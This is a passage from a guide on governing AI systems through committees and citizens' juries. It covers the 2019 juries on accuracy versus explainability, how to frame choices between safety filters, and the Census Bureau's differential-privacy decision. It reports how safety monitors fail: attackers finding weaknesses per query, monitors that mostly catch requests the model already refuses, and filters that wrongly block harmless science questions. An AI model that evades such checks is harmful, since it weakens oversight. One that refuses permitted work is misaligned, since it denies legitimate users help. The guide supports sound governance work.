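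Employees are paid for the time they spend in meetings, but a patient or a delivery driver may lose a day's wages to attend. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable only for part-time or light-touch boards. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries, which few organisations will match. A daily fee that covers reading time as well as meetings is a more realistic minimum. Without one, the affected people who join will mostly be those who can afford to volunteer.

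All members need some training before their first case. Lay members have to learn what a false positive is and what changing a threshold does. Engineers may need to spend a morning in the clinic or call centre that uses their system. Old cases with known outcomes make good practice because members can see what they missed.

According to the guide, being open about a committee's authority and results can build trust, but deliberations need enough confidentiality to keep members safe. Some technical material is dangerous, such as a working method for bypassing a biology filter. The security specialist can examine the method and tell the other members how often it succeeded. Before signing a confidentiality agreement, members should also know what they may say publicly if they resign.

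### Three ways to include affected people

No single person can speak for everyone an AI system affects. There are three common ways to bring those affected into a decision.

| Form | What people do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seat on the committee | Attend every meeting and vote | They see the evidence and can object before the decision | One or two people, outnumbered by specialists, cannot speak for a large and varied group |
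| Consultation | Answer a survey, or join a focus group or roundtable | It reaches many people quickly and cheaply | People have little time to learn, and well-organised interests find it easiest to take part |
| A citizens' jury | Hear witnesses for several days, deliberate and vote | It produces considered views on a difficult trade-off | It is slow and expensive, and depends heavily on the question and the witnesses |

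Of the three, only a seat on the committee gives affected people continuing influence. Two seats are much better than one, because a lone patient who doesn't understand a chart may not want to interrupt eight professionals. But a patient who attends for several years becomes less typical of other patients, so rotation matters more for these seats than for the engineer's.

A consultation can reach more people and still draw mainly on one side's views. *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national institute for AI (The Alan Turing Institute), describes three roundtables with organisations that build, buy or use AI. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from the private sector and only 5 from charities and similar bodies. Small and medium-sized firms make up 99.3% of British businesses, but few attended. The report acknowledges that the discussions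 may have overstated the concerns of well-represented groups.

A jury gives a small number of people time to learn. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) explores juries as an alternative to top-down AI ethics, which experts write, often without the people the systems affect. The RSA, a British charity that has held citizens' juries on AI, asks jurors to represent their community by considering more than their own interests, and compares them to the jury in a criminal trial. It does not claim that such a small group is statistically representative of the public.

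A jury of 18 ordinary citizens may include nobody with kidney disease, so a jury on a transplant system should at least hear from patients as witnesses. An organisation might also give patients two seats for the monthly decisions, consult widely before a change that affects thousands of people, and pay for a jury when a question of values will keep coming up for years.

### Participation for show

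Critics object that this kind of consultation can be just for show. A company can choose the participants, write the question, do what it had already planned, and then publicise the meeting in its annual report. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles that serve mainly as publicity, and a committee or jury can serve the same purpose. It may even do harm, because people who oppose the product have spent their time in meetings and the company can now say that it consulted them.

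Outsiders cannot check an organisation's intentions, but it can answer this objection by making commitments before it invites anyone. It can say which decision is still open, which options it is willing to adopt, who will decide and by when. If the launch date and the design are already fixed, it should call the event a briefing. It can also let participants change the question, pay them, and publish their conclusions in their own words. It should then explain in writing what it changed as a result and why it rejected their other proposals.

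The most convincing evidence is a changed decision. NIHR ARC-GM's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, a project page from an English health research body, lists what happened after the juries. Officials in Greater Manchester used the findings in public awareness campaigns and to build trust in data sharing. The advisory board for the Summary Care Record, a national system of patient records, used them to recommend changes to its communication and public engagement.

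These are real results, and the juries had asked for more transparency and engagement. But the results mostly concern how public bodies talk about data sharing rather than which data they share. Better communication is worth having if the jurors thought the underlying policy was sound, but if they didn't, it is much closer to what the critics describe.

### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

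In early 2019 two British citizens' juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if they became less accurate. Many committees face this trade-off. Explainability reduces a risk because people who can see how a system reached its decision can challenge a mistake, but the systems that are easiest to explain may be less accurate.

The British government asked the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. They considered surveys and focus groups less useful than citizens' juries because people would need time to understand the subject. The ICO commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre in Greater Manchester. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s, provided the facilitators. It reports that the first jury met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February and the second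 in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March.

#### Recruitment and safeguards

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the juries' method and votes. The organisers advertised on a job website and, in Coventry, a volunteering website. From 451 applicants, they chose 18 for each jury, matching the census for England as closely as they could on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the range of opinion in a national survey that asked how comfortable people were with fully automated decisions. They used telephone interviews to exclude anyone with substantial expertise or a special interest in the subject. Each juror received £500 for the five days, plus £25 for expenses.

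The jurors matched the population fairly well. A third had a degree, compared with 27% of the population, and 25% were not white, compared with 15%. The Jefferson Center's page describes the recruitment as random selection, which is misleading because the organisers selected from people who had answered an advertisement. Of the 36, 32 came through the job website. People who never look for work online, or who would never spend a week discussing AI, had little chance of taking part.

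An oversight panel of three people with knowledge of the subject and no stake in the result checked the scenarios, instructions to witnesses, presentations and questionnaires for bias towards either accuracy or explanation. The researchers also separated the people who designed the juries from those who analysed what the jurors said, although one designer later helped to refine the themes.

#### The five days

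On the first two days the jurors heard four expert witnesses. One introduced the trade-off, one explained the law, one argued for accuracy and one argued for explanations. On the third and fourth days the jurors worked through four scenarios. In each, an AI system had to make a decision:

- diagnosing a stroke in the National Health Service (NHS);
- matching donated kidneys to NHS patients;
- shortlisting job applicants for a private company;
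- choosing which offenders a police force would send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them.

Each scenario offered a choice between the same three systems. System A was right 75% of the time and gave a full explanation, so someone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was right 85% of the time and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

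For each scenario, the jurors watched a video interview with someone with relevant experience, and a computer scientist described what the systems would do. The jurors listed advantages and disadvantages in small groups and then voted anonymously. On the last day, they answered general questions about AI decisions.

#### The votes

| Scenario | System A: 75%, full explanation | System B: 85%, partial explanation | System C: 95%, no explanation |
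|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought mainly about lives and about kidneys that might go to waste. One compared a transplant match to a lottery win, whose winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Doctors could still talk to patients and answer their questions. In the recruitment scenario, jurors doubted that there was a single best person for the job, which made accuracy less important. They also thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to improve. They debated criminal justice most passionately. Many wanted explanations as a protection against bias, though some argued that human decisions were biased too and that AI might correct them.

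Asking people whether something is important does not show what they would give up to get it. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors said in answer to a separate question that it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. Most of those who wanted an explanation did not want it enough to accept more failed matches. Van der Veer and colleagues make a similar point about a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, because nobody had asked the physicians to give up any accuracy for it.

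The two juries mostly agreed, except about which system to use for recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while in Manchester six chose each system. Both groups had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators. The organisers would have reported a clear preference for partial explanations if they had run only the Coventry jury, and no preference if they had run only the Manchester one. A committee that can afford only one jury should be cautious about a result that isn't overwhelming.

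Jurors and policymakers met at a workshop in May 2019, and the findings fed into the ICO's national guidance, according to *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from the research centre HeRC. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context of a decision when they explain it. This fits the jurors' views, since none of them wanted an explanation in every context.

### What the organisers assumed

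The organisers chose the three accuracy levels (75%, 85% and 95%) to give the jurors a clear and consistent choice, and did not base them on measurements. This was a legitimate way to isolate a question of value, and the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute openly discussed its limits. Some experts, including participants in the industry roundtables, call the choice between accuracy and explanation a false dichotomy because people can find ways to explain highly accurate systems. Senior executives at one roundtable said that firms sometimes claimed explanations were technically impossible when the real obstacle was cost.

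Van der Veer and colleagues also accept that a simple model sometimes matches a complex one. The 92% vote for kidney transplants therefore shows what jurors would choose if an explanation reduced accuracy by that much, not that a hospital should buy an unexplained system when a clear one performs just as well. A committee that copies the method could ask jurors to vote several times, with explanations reducing accuracy by 1, 5 and then 20 percentage points, to learn roughly where they change their minds.

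The wording of the questions may also have influenced the result. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledged that it may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who receive a correct decision. Some people at the roundtables wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being a misdiagnosed patient. The organisers also left out information about how robust the systems were, which may have made jurors trust the accuracy figures too much.

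The choice of witnesses is another difficulty. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. No rejected applicant or former offender appeared as a witness. Van der Veer and colleagues concede that this may have affected their main finding, the comparison between healthcare and the other fields.

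McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings using the idea of ambivalence. She adds measures, considers other forms of explanation, and argues that the findings might have been different. The jurors never had to say what an explanation should contain or when someone should receive it. A patient might care little about a system's internal reasoning but want to know who had tested it and how to get a second opinion.

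#### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) questions the premise of the exercise, though he does not discuss the juries. He asks whether a more accurate AI system leads to more accurate decisions, since in important matters a person usually decides how to use the system's output, and people often trust a system too little or too much.

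He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. In the juries' recruitment scenario, System B was also 85% accurate and System A 75%.

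The jurors were considering automated decisions, so their figures could apply to a fully automated system. But a hospital would probably have a doctor check a stroke diagnosis, so nobody can assume that System C would lead to correct treatment 95% of the time. The committee would need a test of the doctor and the system working together.

Buijsman acknowledges that the usual technical explanations, such as a list of the factors that influenced an answer, have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He argues that current methods don't yet give users real understanding. Explanations designed for the particular task had better results in a few studies. In a separate experiment on solving puzzles with a chatbot, people who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it when it became less accurate.

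His other argument is that people who want to challenge a decision need to know the reasoning behind it, which they can't learn from an overall accuracy rate. Even so, he accepts that an unexplained system may be justified if it leads to better results.

Buijsman's most useful suggestion for a committee is to use an unexplained system in a role where people can still explain the final decision. The juries never had this option. One hospital tool suggests which tests would help diagnose sepsis, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the results. One health insurer lets an AI system approve straightforward claims but sends every other claim to an employee, who assesses it without the system's help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore ask a person for the reasons. Jurors might have thought of something similar if they could have proposed a fourth system, so organisers should leave time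 for such proposals.

### What citizens should decide, and when

A jury needs days to learn about a subject, so it can't handle an emergency. Suppose someone publishes a method for getting round a biology filter on a Friday night. The company has to find out how the method works, estimate how many people are using it, and decide whether to block a whole category of questions until Monday. Engineers and security specialists have to do this work, and explaining the method to a large group could help it spread.

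Some supporters of citizens' assemblies, which are larger versions of juries, propose that citizens set the values in advance, experts make the urgent technical decisions, and citizens review the experts' conduct afterwards. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did this kind of preparatory work when it turned a national emissions target into concrete policies and debated who should bear the burdens.

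For the biology filter, a jury might decide months in advance how much disruption to honest users is acceptable in an emergency. It might allow staff to block a whole field of biology for 72 hours, as long as they tell users why and leave a way to ask urgent medical questions. On the Friday night, the specialists could act immediately within those limits. Later, a group of citizens would check whether the specialists had kept to the limits and whether the limits had been sensible.

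The proposal depends on the citizens giving specific guidance. If a jury says only that safety and access both matter, the specialists can justify almost anything, and the reviewers will have nothing to compare their decisions with. Jurors should therefore decide what should be done in invented emergencies and give their reasons, as the 2019 jurors did with their four scenarios. No jury will foresee every case, so the specialists also need a rule for going beyond the jury's limits, such as approval from a named executive and an automatic review within a month.

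The reviewers need to know what the specialists knew on the Friday night, including the options they rejected. They may have to see a redacted version of this information, in which case the security specialist on the governance committee would confirm that only details of the attack were removed. The company's records will contain little about a doctor who gave up, for example, so the reviewers should also hear from users whom the block affected.

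## Setting out the options and their costs

Committee members mostly learn about a decision from the paper they receive a few days before the meeting. Whoever writes that paper has a lot of influence, because members rarely vote for an option they haven't read about.

The author should start with the decision, put in one sentence that people can vote on, such as "From 1 March, should the public chatbot use filter A, filter B or no biology filter?" A committee that receives only a topic, such as "Biosecurity update", will probably spend the meeting working out what it is supposed to decide.

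The paper needs at least three options, including doing nothing. If there is only one proposal, members who dislike it can only vote no. Authors who need more options can borrow from published lists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, including filters, identity checks before access, and releasing a model to a few users first. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. Between 51% and 84% agreed that filters would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. The survey did not cover what the measures cost, and only 7.9% of the experts came from industry, so an author can use it to find options but not to estimate their costs.

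The author should assess every option on the same measures. Otherwise, they could praise one filter for the dangerous requests it stops and criticise another for the complaints it causes. For a filter, the basic measures are dangerous requests stopped, harmless requests blocked, delay, computing cost and staff time. For each figure, the author should state who bears the burden, its source and how wrong it could be.

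The nearest public equivalent to such a paper is Anthropic's August 2026 account of Fable 5's biology filter. The company weighed launching with a strict filter, which disadvantaged biologists, against delaying general release for weeks or months while engineers refined it, which would have disadvantaged everyone. The comparison is useful, but Anthropic published it after making the decision and did not estimate how much misuse each option would prevent. Another option is to apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold with two levels of safeguards, the looser of which is open to organisations that apply for access.

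### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its committee has to choose between two filters and no filter.

| Per day | No filter | Filter B | Filter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 0 | 80 | 95 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 0 | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
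| Dangerous share of all blocked requests | none blocked | about 1 in 64 | about 1 in 527 |

Filter A blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. But because only one request in 100,000 is dangerous, almost all the requests that either filter blocks are harmless.

Filter B catches 80 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 63 false positives per catch. Filter A catches 15 more dangerous requests than B but wrongly blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, which is 3,000 false positives per extra catch. Dividing A's total false positives by its total catches gives 526, which understates the false positives per extra catch by a factor of almost six.

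The students, nurses and researchers among those 45,000 are affected most, and some of them will be blocked every day because of their work. Staff would also have to handle appeals. If 1% of wrongly blocked users appealed, filter A would produce 500 appeals a day and filter B 50. The company may also lose customers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded an AI routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards.

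The zero in the "no filter" column also needs checking, because most chatbots already refuse some dangerous requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares four filters on harmful requests that a model had either answered or refused. Across the eight categories of harm, the filters taken together flagged refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones, so they were worse at catching the requests for which they were most needed. If the model would have refused 10 of the 15 extra requests that filter A catches, then A stops only five more than B, with 9,000 false positives for each of the five.

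### When the numbers are uncertain

Nobody knows exactly how many dangerous requests a service receives, because the ones that get through look like ordinary traffic. Suppose the estimate of 100 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Dangerous requests per day | Extra catches with A | Extra false positives with A | False positives per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | about 45,000 | 30,000 |
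| 100 | 15 | about 45,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 150 | about 45,000 | 300 |

The number of false positives barely changes between rows, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in each. A member who would accept 1,000 false positives to catch one more dangerous request should vote for A in the last row and for B in the other two. If every member would choose the same filter in all three rows, the committee can vote without a better estimate. Otherwise it should consider paying for one. A random sample won't help much, since 10,000 requests would probably contain no dangerous ones, so specialists would have to concentrate on the topics where they expect dangerous requests.

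The possibility of a catastrophe makes the choice harder. Suppose each false positive wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time. Filter A is then better if a missed dangerous request does more than $3,000 of harm on average. Most missed requests will do no harm, because the person gives up or fails. But if one in a million led to a disaster costing $10 billion, the average harm would be $10,000 and A would be better. At one in 10 million, the average would be $1,000 and B would be better. The answer changes at about one in 3.3 million, and no test of the filter can show whether the true rate is higher or lower than that. The author should state this threshold and let members debate it.

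Some members will object to averaging a catastrophe with a wasted minute, and will want to avoid the catastrophe almost regardless of the downsides. That position is defensible, but it doesn't necessarily lead to filter A, which still misses five dangerous requests a day, or 1,825 a year. A determined person can also rephrase a blocked request. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have about an even chance of getting past filter B within three attempts and filter A within fourteen. A committee that can't tolerate a single miss should ask for another option, such as suspending accounts after repeated flags or limiting the whole topic to approved users.

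The same kind of calculation applies when a hospital sets the threshold for a clinical alert, or when a statistics agency gives up some accuracy to protect privacy.

### Dominated options and the frontier

An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the engineers also offer filter C, which catches 78 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 9,000 harmless ones. Filter B is better on both measures, so nobody has a reason to choose C unless it has an advantage the author left out, such as a lower price. The undominated options are called the frontier. Here they are no filter, B and A, and choosing between them means giving something up. Members could combine the measures into a single score, but they would first have to agree on weights.

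*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar comparison of real filters. The Anthropic researchers tested four systems for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest checks questions and answers separately. The "exchange" system reads each answer together with its question. The two-stage system screens everything with a small classifier and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses very little compute to analyse the chatbot's internal activity.

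| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system beats both the oldest system and the exchange system on all three measures, so on these measures there is no reason to choose either of them. The production system costs about an eighth as much to run as the two-stage system and appears harder to break, but it refuses more requests. Out of 10 million requests a day, it would refuse 5,000 and the two-stage system 3,600, including correct refusals. Cunningham and colleagues consider the production system the best trade-off. Most committees would probably agree because of the lower running cost, but someone still has to decide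 whether the saving is worth up to 1,400 more wrongly refused requests a day.

Some of the gaps are also too small to justify removing an option. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the production system, and five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system. If they had found one more in the production system, it would have looked worse than the two-stage system.

An option can also look dominated only because the author left out a measure. In a separate test, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did. A scientist on the committee would want the table to include this difference, which an average across all traffic would hide.

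### Checking that the trade-off is real

A trade-off frontier contains only the options that somebody has thought of and tested. Before asking members to give something up, the author should ask the engineers whether a better design could do better on both objectives, how long it would take to build and what it would cost.

Anthropic's filters show why this is worth asking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, the production system refused 0.05% of traffic. Part of that fall did not come from the new design, since the old design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues set it up again for their comparison. The new system still refused less than the old one, resisted attacks better, and cut the filter's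 computing cost by more than 96%.

Much of the saving comes from using two stages. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so engineers can make that stage very sensitive without annoying users. In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which then allows about 99% of those exchanges.

Changes to training can also reduce false refusals. Developers often teach a model to refuse by showing it sample refusals, which usually contain a statement of refusal and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the statement is a cause of false refusals, and that models trained only on the reasons make fewer of them and rarely become less safe.

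The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly argues that interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow, often match opaque ones in accuracy. Because they don't always do so, a committee should ask its engineers for the best interpretable model they can build and compare it with the opaque one on the organisation's own data.

Some apparent improvements come from changing the rules. Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company had started allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities. The change may well be sensible, since defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. But the filter now allows some requests the company used to forbid, so the 60% does not measure how much better it has become at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The author should test the old and new filters on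 the same requests, using the same definition of harm.

A trade-off that exists today may also be gone in six months. The committee can then accept the stricter filter temporarily and set a date to reconsider it, so that the burden on users doesn't become permanent by default.

### What current safeguards cost in refused requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company has since loosened them several times. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

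These reductions are large, but a committee could not use the figures in a decision paper as they stand. The 5% cannot be compared with a rate per request, because a session can contain many requests. The later figures are percentage changes without totals, and some of the blocks may have been correct. A committee at a company in this position should ask for the number of harmless requests blocked per day, broken down by type of user.

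Safeguards also affect the quality of a model's work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. Users may find this loss in quality hard to notice, because the fallback model still answers but sometimes does worse.

Filters often score impressively in researchers' own tests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) introduces a filter called HERALD. One version let through an average of 98.8% of harmless prompts across seven sets of test questions. If that rate held for a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, the filter would wrongly block about 120,000 of them. It wrongly flagged none of the programming and school mathematics questions, but 5.3% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. It would therefore block a much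 larger share of harmless requests on a general chatbot than on a service for programmers.

The hardest cases are harmless requests on dangerous topics. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that filters that read a model's internal activity can have a low rate of false blocking on one standard test, yet block legitimate requests more often when they share a topic with harmful ones. Even the reference versions blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests, or 13% to 26%. These percentages should not be applied to overall traffic, because the 70 requests are typical of what a virologist or a security researcher asks, not of everyday use. Okonkwo and colleagues found similar unevenness in Fable 5's refusals of medical questions.

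An author should therefore give at least two false positive rates, one for ordinary traffic and one for the legitimate users whose questions sound most dangerous. If the second rate is very high, the committee may prefer to make a separate arrangement for those users rather than loosen the filter for everyone.

### "95% accurate" and "5% wrong"

Psychologists have long known that people may react differently to two descriptions of the same fact, such as that a filter is 95% accurate or that it is wrong 5% of the time. Researchers found this effect in two experiments on computer advice. Kim and Song (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a system described as 80% accurate than one described as having a 20% error rate, and most likely to follow one when given no figure. Septiari and Goedono (2019) found that people accepted more advice from a decision aid described as "correct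 in 8 out of 10 cases" than from one described as "incorrect in 2 out of 10".

The evidence is weaker for choosing a system, which is the decision a committee actually makes. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose between three systems on behalf of an organisation. The systems offered the same trade-off between accuracy and explanation as those in the 2019 citizens' juries. Half the participants read accuracy rates and half read error rates. The researchers expected the error wording to push people towards the most accurate system, but found no statistically significant difference in their choices (p = 0.226). The study was not precise enough to rule out a modest effect.

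The wording did affect what people thought of the system they had chosen. Those who read about accuracy rated it as more competent and trusted it more, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A committee that trusts a system slightly too much may check it less often after the vote. The setting influenced the choice itself more clearly. The odds of preferring accuracy to explanation were about 1.9 times as high for a medical system as for a hiring system, in line with the juries' votes.

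Hunsicker and colleagues recruited their participants online and paid them for a task that took about seven minutes. Committee members have longer to think, but they also have jobs and reputations that depend on the outcome, so the result may not apply to them. Giving both versions takes only one sentence, such as "Filter A stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and misses 5." Counts are easier to understand than percentages, provided the author uses the same period and the same total for every option.

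Besides using slanted wording, an author can bias a paper by leaving out a good option, comparing a new filter with an unusually bad old one, or giving a range for the drawbacks but confidently stating a single number for the benefits. The engineer who built filter A is likely to make some of these mistakes without meaning to, so they should supply the data, but someone else should make the final decision about how to present it.

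Someone who did not work on any of the options should check the draft before members see it. For a routine decision, this could be the committee's external member, who would need access to the test results and enough time to recalculate the main figures. For a decision that affects millions of people, the organisation could copy the 2019 juries and appoint a small panel with no stake in the result. The checker should also show the draft to one supporter of each option and ask whether it describes that option fairly. If two supporters disagree about a figure and the checker can't settle it, the author should print both figures and explain why they differ.

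## A worked example from the US Census Bureau

In 2021 a committee at the US Census Bureau decided how much random noise to add to the results of the 2020 census before publishing them. Developers can use the same technique, differential privacy, to protect personal data when they train an AI model, though the census itself is not an AI system. The Bureau also expressed the committee's choice in numbers that anyone can check. In 2026 the government banned the technique and then changed who runs the committee.

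### Why the Bureau added noise

Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would identify a person's answers. After the 2010 census, it published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or almost 500 for each person. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, explained in a sworn statement (*Declaration of John M. Abowd*, 2021) that a single table rarely identifies anyone, but a computer can combine many tables to reconstruct individual records and match them to names. When the Bureau tried this on its 2010 results, it found that the attack exposed information about at least 52 million people, and possibly 179 million.

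The Bureau had already tried simpler protections. Before 1990 it mostly withheld tables about very small groups, but users disliked the gaps and the method did not fully protect people's privacy. It then began swapping records between similar households and kept the details secret, so users could not tell how much the swaps had distorted a table. With differential privacy, the Bureau can publish the whole method except for the random numbers.

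### What ε measures

Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's record, and M is a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into published results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. When ε is close to 0, e^ε is close to 1, and any given result is almost equally likely whichever version is the real one, so someone who reads the results can learn very little about that person. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the bound fails, and it is zero in the simplest form of the definition. In model training, M is the training procedure and the result is the finished model.

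A survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question can achieve this with a coin. You toss it in private and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes will say yes 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no will say it 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that your true answer was yes, and who then heard you say yes, should raise that to about 3%. The researchers can still estimate the true share of yes answers, which is about 30% if 40% of people say yes.

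Abowd (2018) uses this kind of survey to plot accuracy against ε, which he describes as the logarithm of the largest possible Bayes factor. A Bayes factor is the number by which new evidence multiplies the odds of a guess. This limit has to hold for every person, dataset and result, whatever an attacker already knows, so ε is a worst-case bound. Most people's real risk will be lower, perhaps much lower, but ε doesn't show by how much.

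If an organisation publishes two sets of results from the same data, the factors multiply and the two values of ε add. Statisticians can therefore treat ε as a "privacy-loss budget" and divide it among tables. Each extra unit of ε multiplies the worst-case factor by about 2.7.

### How the system works

*Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census*, a 2022 review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, describes the Bureau's system. The system works down from the whole country through states and counties to single blocks. At each level it counts people by characteristics such as race and voting age, then adds noise to the counts. It then adjusts the results so that they are non-negative whole numbers and the county counts add up to their state's total.

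The Census Bureau adds no noise to state population counts because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. After the 2020 census, Minnesota won the last seat over New York by a margin of 26 people.

The committee had to set the total budget, ε, and divide it among geographic levels. Allocating more to counties left less for blocks, unless the committee raised ε. Some areas also fit poorly into the geographic hierarchy. The Navajo Nation, for example, lies in three states, so the Bureau has to add up figures for many small pieces, each with its own noise.

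### Who decided

The decision belonged to the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee. The Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, a newsletter sent to data users before the decision, says all the committee's members were senior career executives, not political appointees. The bureau's *Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee* page listed fifteen seats in February 2026, including those of the heads of the main census and survey programmes, the chief privacy officer and the chief scientist. In 2021 the chief scientist was Abowd, who had led the adoption of differential privacy. Unless the membership was different then, the committee included the system's main advocate.

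State officials, tribal governments, demographers and civil-rights groups could comment, but none of them had a vote.

### From 4.5 to 19.61

The Bureau went through three settings.

| Stage | ε for people | ε for housing | Total | Worst-case factor for people (e^ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, October 2019 to November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | about 55 |
| Test data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 30,000 |
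| Final decision, 8 June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 28 million |

The Bureau made the test data by running the new system on the 2010 census, so that users could compare the output with figures they already had. It kept ε roughly constant across the first four releases, so any improvement between releases came from better software and not from weaker privacy. This was good experimental practice, but many users were alarmed to see large errors in the tables they relied on. The Bureau had to explain that it had chosen a strict setting on purpose and expected to loosen it. A committee that shows outsiders a deliberately strict test should state on the first page that the strictness is deliberate.

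#### The accuracy target

The Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements* describes how it next defined "accurate enough" for the data that states use to draw voting districts. The Department of Justice, which enforces the Voting Rights Act, supplied examples of how people use the figures. From these examples and other comments, the Bureau derived a target for every area with at least 500 people. The largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the census count at least 95% of the time. Nobody had drawn the new districts yet, so the engineers tested the target on existing areas of similar size.

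The target is precise enough for an engineer to test, which few committees achieve. It also reflects choices about values. It covers the figure for the largest group in a town but not for a small minority there, and it does not cover a village of 300 at all.

#### The April test

The engineers then ran the system more than 600 times with different settings. Based on those runs, the committee chose privacy-loss budgets of 10.3 and 1.9 for the next test data, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The Bureau planned to release this data in two versions, one with the old budget and one with the new, so users could see how much the extra ε improved accuracy.

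At the April settings, noise changed a county's population by about 5 people on average. The Bureau estimated that its 2010 count was already uncertain by about 960 people per county, because census-takers miss some people and count others twice. For a single block, the average error from noise was about 3 people and the uncertainty in the 2010 count was about 6.

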